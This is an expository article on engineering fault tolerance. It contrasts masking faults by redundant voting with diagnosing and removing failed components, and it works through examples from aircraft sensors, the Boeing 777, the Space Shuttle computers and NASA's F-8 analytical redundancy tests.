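# Redundancy versus fault diagnosis when the failed component cannot be identified

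## A fault that is detected but cannot be located

Fault tolerance is the part of engineering that keeps a system working, or at least harmless, after something inside it goes wrong. Aircraft, spacecraft and large battery packs depend on it. The usual method is to fit more parts than the job needs and compare them. Comparison is good at detecting a fault but often much worse at locating it.

Two sensors can reveal a fault by disagreeing without showing which one is wrong. Suppose an aircraft has two vanes that measure angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which determines when the aircraft stalls. One vane reads 4 degrees and the other reads 19. The readings are too far apart for both to be right, but the difference is 15 degrees whether the first vane is reading low or the second is reading high. If 19 is the true value, the aircraft may be about to stall and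 the nose should come down, but pushing the nose down is dangerous if the true value is 4.

*Fault Detection and Isolation of Aircraft Air Data/Inertial System* (Berdjag, Cieslak and Zolghadri, 2013) describes a standard way for aircraft to handle a fault that is detected but cannot be located. The flight control computer normally receives three measurements of each quantity. If one source fails, the computer switches it off and uses the mean of the other two. If those two then differ by more than a set threshold, the computer cannot tell which is still valid, so it discards both, including the healthy one, and holds the last correct value.

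### Faults, failures and ambiguity groups

A *fault* is a defect or wrong state in a component, such as a bent vane or a stuck bit in memory. A *failure* is the loss of function that the fault causes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) adds a third term, *error*, for the wrong internal state that a fault produces. The system fails only if the error reaches the service it delivers. Many errors never do, which makes fault tolerance possible. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), instead reserves "failure" for a permanent interruption of a function.

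*Detection* means establishing that some fault is present, and *isolation* means establishing which component has it. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) combines the two, defining failure detection as finding out both whether components have failed and which ones. That definition leaves no term for the case of the two vanes, where a fault is detected but cannot be located.

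Whether a fault counts as isolated also depends on how precisely its location needs to be known. NASA (2012), in a draft handbook on fault management, defines isolation as finding the possible locations of a cause "to a defined level of granularity". Identifying the faulty box is enough for a mechanic who replaces whole boxes, but not for a computer that has to choose between two sensors inside the box.

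An *ambiguity group* is the set of components any of which could be the failed one, given what the system has observed. According to the *Glossary* (2017) from DSI, a vendor of diagnostic software, a set of components is an ambiguity group if diagnostics can narrow the fault down to that set but no further. The two vanes form an ambiguity group.

*Masking* means producing a correct output despite a fault, usually by voting, without needing to know where the fault is. A system that masks well can lose its spare parts one after another unnoticed, so, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, practical designs generally add error detection.

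### Hard to locate, or impossible

Some faults are hard to find because the evidence is poor. A sensor that drifts slowly inside a noisy signal is like this, and a longer recording or a better filter will eventually expose it. The two vanes are a different matter. Write the true angle as x and the readings as

y₁ = x + f₁ and y₂ = x + f₂,

where f is the error of each vane and is zero for a healthy one. The only check available is the difference, or *residual*:

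r = y₁ − y₂ = f₁ − f₂.

A residual of −15 is equally consistent with f₁ = −15 and a healthy second vane, or with f₂ = 15 and a healthy first vane. Even an hour of noiseless data would not show which vane had failed.

*Optimal Sensor Placement in Lithium-Ion Battery Pack for Fault Detection and Isolation* (Cheng, D'Arpino and Rizzoni, 2020) counts a model's equations and unknowns to test whether a fault can be detected and whether it can be told apart from another fault. A fault is structurally detectable if its equation lies in a part of the model that has more equations than unknowns, since the surplus equation serves as a consistency check. It is structurally isolable from a second fault if its equation still lies in such a part after the analyst removes the second fault's equation.

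The two vanes give two equations in one unknown, x, so a fault in either is detectable. Removing the second vane's equation leaves one equation in one unknown, which any reading satisfies, so a fault in the first vane is not isolable from a fault in the second. With a third vane, removing one equation still leaves two in one unknown. Those two can be checked against each other, which makes it possible to tell the faults apart.

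A fault can be detectable but impossible to locate even when the sensors measure different things. In the simplest battery model that Cheng and colleagues use, four equations link five unknowns in a single cell: terminal voltage, open-circuit voltage, current, state of charge and temperature. One sensor supplies the missing equation but leaves none for checking. A current sensor and a voltage sensor together give one surplus equation, which is enough to detect a fault in either. Removing either sensor's equation removes the surplus, so the fault cannot be traced to one of the two sensors, just as it cannot with two identical vanes.

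A fault that fails the structural test cannot be located with the model and sensors the analyst has specified. Even if it passes, it may be impossible to locate in practice, because noise and modelling error can also make equations disagree.

Isolation also gets harder as the list of possible faults grows. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) explains that an engineer can check detectability one fault at a time, but isolability involves all the faults together. A newly recognised fault can therefore make an old one ambiguous without any change to the hardware. The number of sensors also sets a limit. *Thermal Fault Detection and Localization Framework for Large Format Batteries* (2021) states that K sensors can distinguish at most K additive faults. For a battery with more possible hot spots than thermometers, it divides the hot spots into K zones and puts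 one thermometer in each, so the designers choose in advance which hot spots will share an ambiguity group.

Resolving a true ambiguity requires new information, which need not come from another sensor. Berdjag and colleagues studied a fault in which a sensor adds an unwanted oscillation to its signal. They filtered each source separately for that oscillation and used the flight control law to rule out movements that the pilot had commanded. In simulations of an angle-of-attack measurement with one source already offline, the method identified the second bad source in 0.22 to 0.40 seconds for oscillations of 0.2 to 10 hertz, which ordinary voting could not have done. The method depends on knowing what the fault looks like, so the same filter would not detect a vane stuck at a constant offset.

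### How many copies it takes

Coding theory specifies how much redundancy is enough. In a repetition code, a sender transmits each bit n times and the receiver takes the majority. According to the *Repetition code* entry in Error Correction Zoo, an online catalogue of codes, n copies reveal up to n − 1 wrong values and, for odd n, correct up to (n − 1)/2. The general theorem, stated in Stanford University lecture slides, rounds this fraction down to a whole number, so it also covers even n.

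Comparing n copies can detect up to n − 1 faulty ones, because a single healthy copy will disagree with them. A fault goes undetected only when every copy is wrong in the same way. Correction is harder because the healthy copies must outnumber the faulty ones.

| Sensors | Wrong readings that comparison can reveal | Wrong readings that a majority can correct | Failed sensors the system can lose if it knows which they are |
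|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

An old piece of advice to sailors was to take one chronometer or three, never two. This slightly undervalues a second chronometer, because a disagreement between the two reveals that something is wrong. However, the sailor still can't tell from the disagreement which one to navigate by.

With three sensors, a system can outvote a single bad reading when they split 2–1. But the same split appears when two sensors are wrong and happen to agree, and then the system rejects the only good one. It can catch both cases by stopping at every disagreement, but if it accepts every majority in order to correct the first case, it will get the second wrong. A designer therefore cannot claim the full power of three sensors to detect faults and their full power to correct them at the same time.

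A fourth sensor lets the system detect two matching wrong readings, although four sensors can correct no more wrong readings than three. In a set of three, two wrong sensors that agree outvote the healthy one. In a set of four, they tie 2–2 with the healthy pair, so the system cannot tell which pair is right, but it can detect the tie and stop. With five sensors, the healthy side wins 3–2, and it takes three matching wrong readings to defeat the vote.

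The last column of the table shows that if every failed sensor could be identified, two sensors would tolerate as many faults as three do by majority vote, and three as many as five. Even partial knowledge of which sensors have failed helps, because the majority limit applies to faults present at the same time. A system of five that correctly removes each failed sensor before the next one fails can survive three faults in sequence and still have two sensors to compare.

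Applying this rule for bits to sensors assumes that all the copies measure the same quantity, but two thermometers at opposite ends of a room can differ even when both are working. It also assumes that "different" has a clear meaning. Healthy sensors never agree to the last decimal, so the designer has to choose a tolerance that is loose enough to avoid flagging healthy sensors as faulty but tight enough to catch one that is drifting. According to Berdjag and colleagues, aircraft makers must set these thresholds in advance for every flight scenario, through long and costly experiments, and the monitor declares a source faulty only after it has stayed outside the threshold for a specified time.

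A bit has only one wrong value, so all the wrong copies in a repetition code match. A sensor can give many different wrong readings, so sensors that fail independently are unlikely to agree. If four vanes read 4.0, 4.1, 19 and −7, the matching pair is probably right, although the counting rule gives no guarantee after two faults. The rule is therefore pessimistic for independent failures, but not for two probes that freeze in the same cloud, because their wrong readings may match.

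Voting also assumes that every computer has the same readings. However, a faulty component can send different values to different recipients, which Hodson and colleagues call an asymmetric, or Byzantine, failure. In their example of a lander with three altimeters, the three flight computers exchange the readings in two rounds until they hold identical copies before selecting the middle value.

### Mask, diagnose or withdraw

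A designer facing the two vanes has three broad responses.

The first is to *mask* the fault by adding a third vane, so that a vote can override the faulty one. Averaging the two existing vanes would not mask it, because a 15-degree error would still leave an error of 7.5 degrees. The second is to *diagnose* the fault by using other evidence, such as airspeed, acceleration or the known signature of a fault, to narrow the ambiguity group to one vane, and then to remove that vane. The third is to *withdraw* the function that depends on the vanes, leaving the pilots or some simpler system to manage without it.

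Hodson and colleagues name two desirable properties of a scheme that identifies failed components: completeness, meaning it picks out every failed component, and correctness, meaning it never picks out a healthy one. A system that cannot tell which of two vanes has failed must choose between these properties. Discarding both vanes is complete but not correct, and a system that does this often will run out of sensors. Keeping both until the evidence is conclusive protects the healthy vane but leaves the faulty one connected to the controls. In practice, designs mix the two approaches.

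Two computers can form a self-checking pair, which compares their outputs and goes silent if they differ. Suppose each computer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a mission, independently of the other. The chance that at least one fails, silencing the pair, is 1 − 0.999², or about 2 in 1,000. The pair can give a wrong output only if both fail, and the chance of that is 1 in a million. The pair is therefore about twice as likely as a single computer to give no answer, but at least a thousand times less likely to give a wrong one. The silence also identifies the failed pair to the rest of the system, so a second pair can take over without anyone finding out which computer was at fault.

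A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a fault. A *fail-passive* system disconnects without causing a dangerous output, and a person or another system has to take over.

Which of these a function needs depends first on whether it has a safe state, a condition in which it can stop without harm. Hodson and colleagues ask designers to identify the worst effect of losing each function and, separately, the worst effect of that function acting wrongly. Withdrawing a function means accepting its loss to prevent it from acting wrongly. This is well worth doing for a factory press, since a stopped press hurts nobody, but it may not be worth doing for the only computer steering a spacecraft.

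Time matters as much. NASA defines *time to criticality* as the time a failure's effects take to spread from their origin to the point where they irrevocably compromise an objective. Diagnosis is an option only if

time to detect + time to isolate + time to respond < time to criticality.

Withdrawal has to meet a similar deadline, but the time needed to reach the safe state replaces the time needed to isolate the fault and respond. Masking by a vote that is already running has almost no delay, so failures with fast effects often require it. Hodson and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft whose attitude control malfunctions during docking. In the worst case, the spacecraft collides and the crew is lost in under a minute. An onboard computer might have time to find the fault, but controllers on the ground would have very little.

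Both conditions can change during a single flight. At cruising height, a fail-passive design is adequate because the autopilot can disconnect and hand over to pilots who have time to assess the situation. Thirty feet above a runway hidden in fog, the pilots may have no time to take over and nothing outside to steer by, so the autopilot has to finish the landing.

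## The case for voting: mask the fault without naming it

An autopilot thirty feet above a foggy runway has no time to identify a failed sensor, but it does not need to if it has three sensors and votes on their readings. The vote runs on every cycle, whether or not anything is wrong, so two healthy readings override a bad one as soon as it appears.

*Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (Lala and Harper, 1994) shows how little time a control system can have to deal with a fault. An unstable fighter aircraft can go out of control if correct commands do not reach its control surfaces every 40 to 100 milliseconds. Some advanced jet engines can blow up if their controller misses a deadline of 20 to 50 milliseconds. A system that masks the fault can keep flying the aircraft and leave the diagnosis for later.

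Voting also copes with faults that nobody foresaw. The usual alternative is to list the ways the equipment can fail and design a defence against each. Lala and Harper, who built fault-tolerant computers at the Draper Laboratory, calculate how complete that list would have to be. Suppose the system may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour, and each of its computers fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Then at most 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ of the faults, or one in 100,000, may get past the defences, and the designer has to convince a certification authority that the faults occurring in service will stay within that limit. Lala and Harper think it far cheaper to show that a system has enough separate units, properly connected, to outvote a faulty one whatever it does.

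*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) takes the same position in its design for a NASA flight control computer. The design makes no assumptions about how a unit fails. If a module produces bad data, the system does not determine whether the processor or the memory caused the error, because the other modules outvote the faulty one either way.

### How much three units gain

Let R be the probability that one unit works for the whole mission. Three units with a majority vote succeed if all three work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3R²(1 − R). Adding these gives

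R₃ = R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

For R = 0.99 this is 2.9403 − 1.9406 = 0.9997. The chance of failure drops from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000.

Subtracting R from R₃ gives the gain from voting:

R₃ − R = R(1 − R)(2R − 1).

Majority voting among three units is less reliable than a single unit when R, the probability that each unit works, is below 0.5. If R is 0.4, the majority is correct with probability 0.352.

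Even a computer reliable enough for an aircraft will eventually fall to a reliability of 0.5 if it runs without repair. If units fail at a constant rate λ, their reliability is R = e^(−λt), which reaches 0.5 at t = 0.69/λ. The voting trio also has a shorter average life than a single unit, 5/(6λ) against 1/λ, because it stops working at the second failure. Voting therefore suits an aircraft that mechanics can repair between flights much better than it suits a probe on a ten-year cruise with no spares.

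The formula also shows that a plain vote among three is not enough for an airliner. Wensley and colleagues estimated that a main processor would fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. Over a ten-hour flight, R is then about 0.999, and a system of three fails on about three flights in a million, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. This is 300 times Lala and Harper's target of 10⁻⁹.

SIFT therefore votes first and diagnoses afterwards. Each processor records any disagreement it finds. A supervisory program, which itself runs on several processors with a vote, uses these records to decide which unit is faulty and moves that unit's tasks elsewhere. Those tasks then have three working processors again, so the vote can mask another fault. Because of the vote, diagnosis doesn't have to finish within milliseconds, but it still has to be quick, because the reliability model assumes that a second processor failure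 before the tasks have moved will bring down the system.

The calculation for three units assumes that they fail independently, which a shared design flaw or a patch of ice would violate. It also assumes a perfect voter. If the voter works with probability V, the whole expression must be multiplied by V, so with R = 0.99, any voter below about 0.9903 makes the three-unit system less reliable than one unit. Designers can replicate the voter too, or move the final vote as close as possible to the moving part it controls.

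### What a voter does with a drifting value

Strict *majority voting* compares outputs bit for bit and passes on the value that at least two units share. This works for computers under conditions that Lala and Harper list: the machines must start in identical states, receive identical inputs, carry out the same operations and stay within a fixed time of each other. Healthy machines then produce identical outputs, so any machine that differs from the majority is faulty, and no one has to choose a tolerance.

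Readings from healthy sensors almost never match bit for bit, so they need a voter that doesn't depend on exact matches. *Mid-value selection* sorts the three readings and takes the middle one. If at most one reading is bad, the middle one is either healthy or lies between two healthy readings.

*Averaging with outlier rejection* finds the middle value, discards any reading more than a set distance from it and averages the rest. Berdjag and colleagues describe an industrial scheme that instead uses a weighted average, with a weight of 0.5 for the middle reading and 0.25 for each of the other two. A separate monitor checks for a source that stays too far from the result for too long.

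The computer scientist Keith Marzullo proposed *interval fusion*, which treats each reading as a range that must contain the true value if the sensor is healthy. With n sensors and at most f faulty ones, the method finds every point that lies in at least n − f of the ranges and outputs the smallest interval that covers them all. At least n − f sensors are healthy, and their ranges all contain the true value, so the output always contains it too.

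Suppose the true angle of attack is 4.0 degrees. Two healthy vanes read 3.9 and 4.1 while a third drifts upwards from 4.0. The cutoff for outliers is 1 degree, and each range extends 0.5 degrees either side of its reading.

| Method | Third vane at 4.0 | Third vane at 5.0 | Third vane at 6.0 | Third vane at 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact majority | no majority | no majority | no majority | no majority |
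| Mid-value selection | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Average after rejecting outliers | 4.0 | 4.33 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Weighted average, before the monitor removes a source | 4.0 | 4.28 | 4.53 | 7.78 |
| Interval fusion | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3.6 to 4.6 | 3.6 to 4.4 | 3.6 to 4.4 |

Mid-value selection handles the drift best, since the output moves by only a tenth of a degree however far the third vane drifts. The plain average follows the bad vane by a third of its drift until the vane crosses the cutoff, then jumps back. The weighted average follows it by a quarter until the monitor removes the vane, when the output jumps to the mean of the other two. Berdjag and colleagues count this jump as a weakness of the existing method. With interval fusion, the output interval stretches towards the drifting vane for as long as that vane's range overlaps a healthy one, but it always contains the true value.

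These differences weaken the claim that voting needs no model of the fault. The claim holds for exact majority voting. Mid-value selection can also produce an output without a model, but the system still needs a threshold for dropping a bad sensor, and the right threshold depends on what the aircraft is doing. Outputs that stay close together in level flight can spread far apart in a fast manoeuvre. According to Lala and Harper, setting these thresholds caused "considerable headaches" during development of the F-16 fighter, whose four computers only had to agree approximately. They also cite an evaluation of five voting algorithms, including mid-value selection, against six kinds of error such as a constant offset, a steady drift and a stuck value. None of the five was completely adequate, and the evaluators concluded that designing a good voter takes extensive knowledge of the errors it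 must handle. The argument from unforeseen faults is therefore much stronger for computers with identical inputs than for the sensors that supply them.

### Faults that look different to different observers

Giving every computer identical inputs is difficult. For example, a weak transmitter on a data bus can produce a signal that one receiver reads as a 1 and another as a 0. Lala and Harper describe this as a commonly observed cause of Byzantine faults.

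Wensley and colleagues show how such a fault defeats mid-value selection. Each of three computers periodically resets its clock to the middle of the three clocks' values to stop them drifting apart. Suppose clock A pulses at 100 microseconds and clock B, which runs slightly slower, at 104. Clock C is faulty, and its ragged pulse registers at 98 on A's detector and at 106 on B's. Computer A has the values 98, 100 and 104, so it keeps its own 100. Computer B has 100, 104 and 106, so it keeps its own 104. Neither computer ever corrects its clock, and the two healthy clocks drift apart until the system fails.

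Wensley and colleagues report a proof that no algorithm can reliably synchronise three clocks if one of them may behave arbitrarily. The problem of reaching agreement despite such faults, now known as the Byzantine generals problem, came out of their project. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved more generally that, without signed messages, agreement despite f such faults needs at least 3f + 1 units.

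The proof relies on an ambiguity group. Suppose computer S reads a sensor and sends the value to computers P and Q, which then compare what they received. P received 4 from S, but Q reports that S sent 19. Either Q is faulty and changed the value, or S is faulty and sent two different values. P has the same evidence in both cases, so it must act the same way. If Q is the faulty one, then S is healthy and P must use 4. P therefore uses 4 whenever it receives these two messages.

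Q has received 19 from S and a report of 4 from P. By the same reasoning, it must use 19 in case P is faulty. But if S is the faulty computer, P uses 4 and Q uses 19, so two healthy computers disagree.

A fourth computer, T, resolves this. P now has three versions of the value, one directly from S and one each relayed by Q and T. If S is healthy and Q is not, P has two correct copies and one that may be wrong. If S is faulty, the other three are healthy and relay exactly what they received, so all three end up with the same set of values. They can take the majority or, if there is none, a default agreed in advance. They may all be using a wrong reading, but it is the same one, and comparison with other sensors can deal with it later.

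The impossibility result extends to f faults if 3f computers are divided into three groups of f, with each group acting as one computer in the three-way case. Agreement fails for the same reason, so at least 3f + 1 computers are needed. Signed messages remove the difficulty because Q cannot forge S's signature. If P receives both 4 and 19 with valid signatures from S, P can detect that S is faulty.

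Lala and Harper add that to tolerate f faults, agreement without signed messages takes f + 1 rounds of exchange and 2f + 1 separate paths between units, with all units running within a fixed time of each other. An ordinary set of three computers with a majority vote does not meet these requirements for even one fault. But the fourth unit does not have to be a full computer, because Draper built triple computers that met the requirements by adding simple devices that only copied and passed on data. A NASA spacecraft design by Loveless also tolerates one Byzantine fault with three main computers, and relies on spares and the crew to handle further faults.

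Lala and Harper defend this approach against critics who have called it overdesigned for faults too strange to happen. In their experience with their own systems and other people's, such faults are not rare. A more recent case may support them. In June 2020 an Airbus A330 lost all three primary flight computers while landing at Taipei and stopped with ten metres of runway left. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, attributes the shutdown to the Byzantine generals problem.

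### Nine processors in the Boeing 777

The Boeing 777 uses voting at several points between its sensors and its control surfaces. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), an account from inside the company, describes three primary flight computers that turn the pilots' inputs into commands for the control surfaces. Each computer contains three processing lanes, so nine processors run the same calculations.

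The lanes that Bartley calls identical do the same calculations on different hardware. FlightGlobal reports that the three lanes in each computer use different microprocessors. Lala and Harper, writing during development, name the chips as the Motorola 68040, the Intel 80486 and the AMD 29050. The original plan had twelve processors and software in three programming languages. The designers later cut this to nine processors and a single language, Ada, though they were still considering three different compilers for the three chips.

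The first vote is on the inputs. For height above the ground, each computer takes the middle of three radio altimeter readings. If one altimeter reads 500 feet when the aircraft is at 200, the computer uses one of the other two readings.

The next vote takes place inside each computer. All three lanes calculate the results, and one lane acts as master and sends them out. If one lane produces a wrong output, the other two declare it failed.

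The three computers then compare their commands. For each actuator, every computer sends the middle of the three commands, even if it calculated a different one. The electronic units that drive the actuators therefore receive the same command from all three computers.

An airline does not have to ground the aircraft to repair a lane, because the aircraft performs normally without it. According to Bartley, a 777 may carry passengers for ten days with two of its nine lanes not working, if the two are in different computers. With an entire primary flight computer not working, it may fly for one day.

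### Four computers and a backup in the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle needed masking because its airframe was unstable. *Top-Level Design Drivers/Requirements*, a NASA account of the Shuttle's avionics, explains that no one could fly it by hand even briefly during ascent or the aerodynamic part of re-entry without constant automatic stabilisation. According to Lala and Harper, the designers had to build a computer system that could still perform the full mission after any one failure and bring the Shuttle back to a runway after any two.

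Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (1976) describes how four off-the-shelf computers did this. They ran the same program on the same inputs and exchanged synchronisation signals to keep in step. In Sklaroff's account, a fifth computer handled less critical work. Lala and Harper describe it as a backup with the same hardware but independently written software, to which the crew could manually switch control if a software error disabled the other four.

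The final vote was hydraulic. Each computer sent commands on its own channel to an actuator in which four hydraulic elements pushed on the same output. If one computer sent a bad command, the other three elements overpowered the one it controlled. The resulting pressure difference showed which element disagreed with the others, and if the difference lasted too long, the actuator bypassed that element.

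A faulty computer could therefore go on sending wrong commands indefinitely without harming the flight, which gave the other computers time to identify it. In each cycle, every computer added up its critical commands and sent the total to the others. Each computer compared the totals it received bit by bit with its own, and voted against any computer whose total mismatched twice in a row. Two votes against a computer switched on a failure signal on the crew's panel. The crew could choose in advance whether a computer that was voted out would automatically stop transmitting. The comparison took less than 0.2 percent of the processor's capacity. A separate timeout test caught computers that failed to communicate on schedule.

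### When only two sources are left

Once a system has rejected one of three sources, voting cannot settle a disagreement between the other two, as with the two vanes. In the 777, if one radio altimeter has already failed and the other two differ by more than a set amount, the flight computers discard both readings. The air data scheme that Berdjag and colleagues describe handles such a disagreement the same way.

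With only two channels left, the Shuttle's actuator no longer bypassed either one. Two hydraulic elements given conflicting commands then pushed against each other in a physical deadlock until someone reset one of the channels by hand. Comparing totals still showed that the two computers disagreed, but finding the failed one required each computer to test itself.

Self-testing was less thorough than comparison. Sklaroff reports that the built-in error checks covered 36.9 percent of the critical hardware in the central processor, excluding its memory and power supply. Adding a timer that caught stalled programs raised this to 68.5 percent, and a short test program in microcode raised it to 88.7 percent. A longer program could reach 96.8 percent, but it needed too much memory and processing time to run in flight, so the designers accepted 88.7 percent.

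Sklaroff also gives a formula for how good the identification has to be. Let q be the probability that one computer fails during the rest of the mission, and let c be the probability that the system correctly identifies and removes a failed one. Ignoring false alarms, the probability of losing the pair is

q − (2c − 1)q(1 − q).

With perfect identification, c = 1 and the result is q², because both computers have to fail. With c = 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin, the result is q, the same as with one computer. Below 0.5, flying with one computer would be safer than flying with two.

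Berdjag and colleagues, at the universities of Valenciennes and Bordeaux, used their oscillation filters to try to overcome this limit for sensors. Their work was part of ADDSAFE, a European project on aircraft fault detection.

While three sources are available, the method takes a weighted vote. Each source's weight depends on how closely it agrees with another source, so a source that moves away from the rest loses influence gradually. Each source also has a counter that goes up by two when the source agrees with no other, stays the same when it agrees partly, and goes down by one when it agrees fully. The system removes a source if its counter reaches a limit. By then the source's weight is already zero, so the output does not jump.

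With two sources left, the method stops comparing them and relies on the filters. When an oscillation appears, a filter's output shifts to a new level rather than oscillating with it, so a fixed threshold can detect the change. The designer can set that threshold from the sensor's known noise. Since each filter uses only one source, the method would also work with a single source left.

They tested both parts on a detailed simulation of a commercial aircraft, using oscillations in angle of attack of 0.5 and 1 degree at four frequencies from 0.2 to 10 hertz. When all three sources started healthy, soft voting took 0.07 to 0.63 seconds to identify the faulty one. With one source already offline, the filters took 0.22 to 0.40 seconds. The filters were slower than the three-source vote in seven of the eight cases. The exception was the smallest and slowest oscillation, where they took 0.40 seconds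 and the vote took 0.63.

The filters work only on a kind of fault known in advance, so the method gives up the main advantage of voting. Its designers tuned the filters on one of the test cases, an oscillation of 0.5 degrees at 0.7 hertz. They also report no false-alarm rate, and with two sources left, a false alarm would remove a healthy sensor and leave the aircraft with only one.

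## The case for diagnosis: find the failed component and remove it

Voting can mask a failed sensor, but if the system does not identify and remove it, that sensor and the next one to fail can outvote the last healthy one.

Diagnosis can also save hardware. Wheeler, Seiler and colleagues point out in *Performance Analysis of Fault Detection Systems* that duplicated equipment is impractical on many drones because it adds too much size, weight and power consumption. Maintenance crews need a diagnosis too, because they can't learn which part to replace from a vote that hides the fault. Dallabona, Blanke and colleagues (2023) report in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* that defects in the system that adjusts the blades' angle cause up to 20 percent of a wind turbine's downtime, and that repairs far offshore are slow and expensive.

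Sklaroff's formula for a pair of Shuttle computers also shows how good a diagnosis must be before two sensors can replace three. Let q again be the probability that one unit fails during the mission, and let e be the probability that the system then removes the wrong one or cannot decide. The probability of losing the pair can be rewritten as

P₂ = q² + 2q(1 − q)e.

For a majority vote among three, it is

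P₃ = q² + 2q(1 − q)q.

The pair with diagnosis and the trio are equally reliable when the probability of a wrong diagnosis, e, equals the probability that a sensor fails, q. If a sensor fails on one mission in 1,000, the diagnosis must be right 999 times in 1,000 for the pair to match the trio. If the diagnosis is right 9,999 times in 10,000, the pair fails on about 1.2 missions in a million and the trio on 3. These figures leave out false alarms, which would make the pair fail more often.

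### The parity method

The pattern of disagreement between sensors can show which one has failed. The *parity method* extracts this pattern by cancelling out the quantity that the sensors are measuring. Write the readings as

y = Hx + f,

where y lists the n readings, x lists the unknown quantities, H describes how each reading depends on them, and f lists the sensor errors. Then choose a matrix V such that VH = 0. Multiplying the readings by V gives the residual

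r = Vy = VHx + Vf = Vf.

The true state x has dropped out, so apart from noise the residual r depends only on the faults. If only sensor i is wrong, r is the i-th column of V multiplied by the size of the error. The direction of r therefore identifies the sensor, and its length gives the size of the fault. Two faults can be told apart only if their columns point in different directions. Opposite directions count as the same, because an error can be positive or negative.

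For two angle-of-attack vanes, V is the single row (1, −1). Its columns, 1 and −1, lie on the same line, so no residual can identify which vane has failed.

With three vanes, V can have two rows, which give the residuals r₁ = y₁ − y₂ and r₂ = y₂ − y₃. An error of size f then leaves a different pattern for each vane:

| Faulty vane | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | 0 |
| 2 | −f | f |
| 3 | 0 | −f |

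Readings of 4, 19 and 4 degrees give the residual (−15, 15), which matches an error of 15 degrees in vane 2. But the same residual appears if the true angle is 19 degrees and vanes 1 and 3 both read 15 degrees low. Faults in any two vanes can produce any residual, because their columns point in different directions and can be combined to reach every point in the plane. With three vanes, the designer can locate a fault only by assuming that no more than one has failed.

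Many monitors simplify the residual to a list of yes-or-no answers. The *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* calls the list that each fault should produce its *signature*. Suppose a monitor compares vanes 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, and records 1 for each disagreement and 0 for each agreement. A fault in vane 1 produces 1, 0, 1, a fault in vane 2 produces 1, 1, 0, and a fault in vane 3 produces 0, 1, 1. Two unequal faults produce 1, 1, 1 whichever vanes they are in, so the monitor can identify a failed vane only if the other two are working. The guide calls isolation *weak* if it relies on an assumption like this about the number of faults. *Strong* isolation handles any number of simultaneous faults, but it often needs more measurements than the system has.

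A fault is harder to locate than to detect, partly because locating it requires the whole signature to be correct. One disagreement is enough to detect a fault, but to identify vane 1, two checks must exceed their thresholds and the third must stay below its own. If one of the two falls just short, the signature is 1, 0, 0 or 0, 0, 1, which matches none of the vanes.

### Unlike sensors on the NASA F-8

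When an aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes disagree, a computer can identify the faulty one without a third vane. Lift depends on angle of attack and speed, so the computer can estimate the angle from the measured speed and acceleration and compare it with each vane's reading. This method, called *analytical redundancy*, checks a sensor against a value computed from other kinds of sensor and a model of the system.

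*Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis* (Deckert, 1983) reports flight tests of this idea on the F-8 Digital Fly-by-Wire, a NASA research aircraft with computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. The Draper Laboratory began the project in 1975, hoping the aircraft could tolerate a first sensor failure with only two sensors of each type instead of three. The resulting program monitored ten pairs of instruments.

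The program first averages the difference between the two sensors in a pair over a short window. It reports a fault if the average exceeds three-quarters of the smallest offset the designers wanted to locate. For the vanes, that offset was 2 degrees, so the threshold was 1.5 degrees, and the window lasted about half a second. The sign of the difference narrows the search. If vane 1 reads higher, the program only has to consider whether vane 1 is too high or vane 2 is too low.

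The program uses the unlike sensors only at this point. For each vane, it calculates the lift and drag from that vane's reading, the speed and the elevator's position. It then compares the acceleration these forces would cause with the acceleration the accelerometers measure. The healthy vane's prediction should be close to the measurement, while the failed vane's should be off by a predictable amount.

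To decide when the evidence is strong enough, the program uses a modified *sequential probability ratio test*. Let Y be the residual on each sample, μ the residual that a fault would cause, and σ² the variance of the noise. The standard test adds up

S = Σ (μ/σ²)(μ/2 − Y).

Samples near μ lower the score S, and samples near zero raise it. When S reaches −9.2, the natural logarithm of 1/10,000, the data are 10,000 times more probable if the sensor has failed than if it is healthy. The test can stop as soon as there is enough evidence, so large faults take less time to confirm than small ones.

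The standard test could mark a healthy sensor as failed because of a small, steady error in the model. Draper's version therefore adds a term to the score for the largest error that healthy instruments and an imperfect model might produce, so that a residual this error could explain no longer counts against the sensor. The program marks the sensor as failed conditionally once the score falls below zero, which lets the control system give priority to the other sensor, and unconditionally once the score reaches −9.2. It never marks one sensor as failed merely because the other looks healthy. If it reaches no decision within a time limit, it cancels the alarm and starts again.

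The program flew 13 times between September 1979 and July 1981, for about nine hours. It ran alongside the existing fault detection software and did not affect the controls. Pilots inserted simulated faults through a panel in the cockpit. The table gives average times to locate faults in near-steady flight. Each constant offset was one and a half times the smallest offset the designers wanted to locate, which for a vane means 3 degrees.

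| Sensor | What the program checked it against | Constant offset | Steady drift | Jump to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack vane | Acceleration predicted from lift and drag | 0.54 s | 2.1 s | 0.12 s |
| Roll-rate gyroscope | Change in measured attitude | 0.48 s | 1.44 s | 0.06 s |
| Pitch-rate gyroscope | Change in measured attitude | 0.9 s | 1.8 s | 0.24 s |
| Normal accelerometer | Change in velocity through the air | 6.51 s | 3.84 s | 0.36 s |
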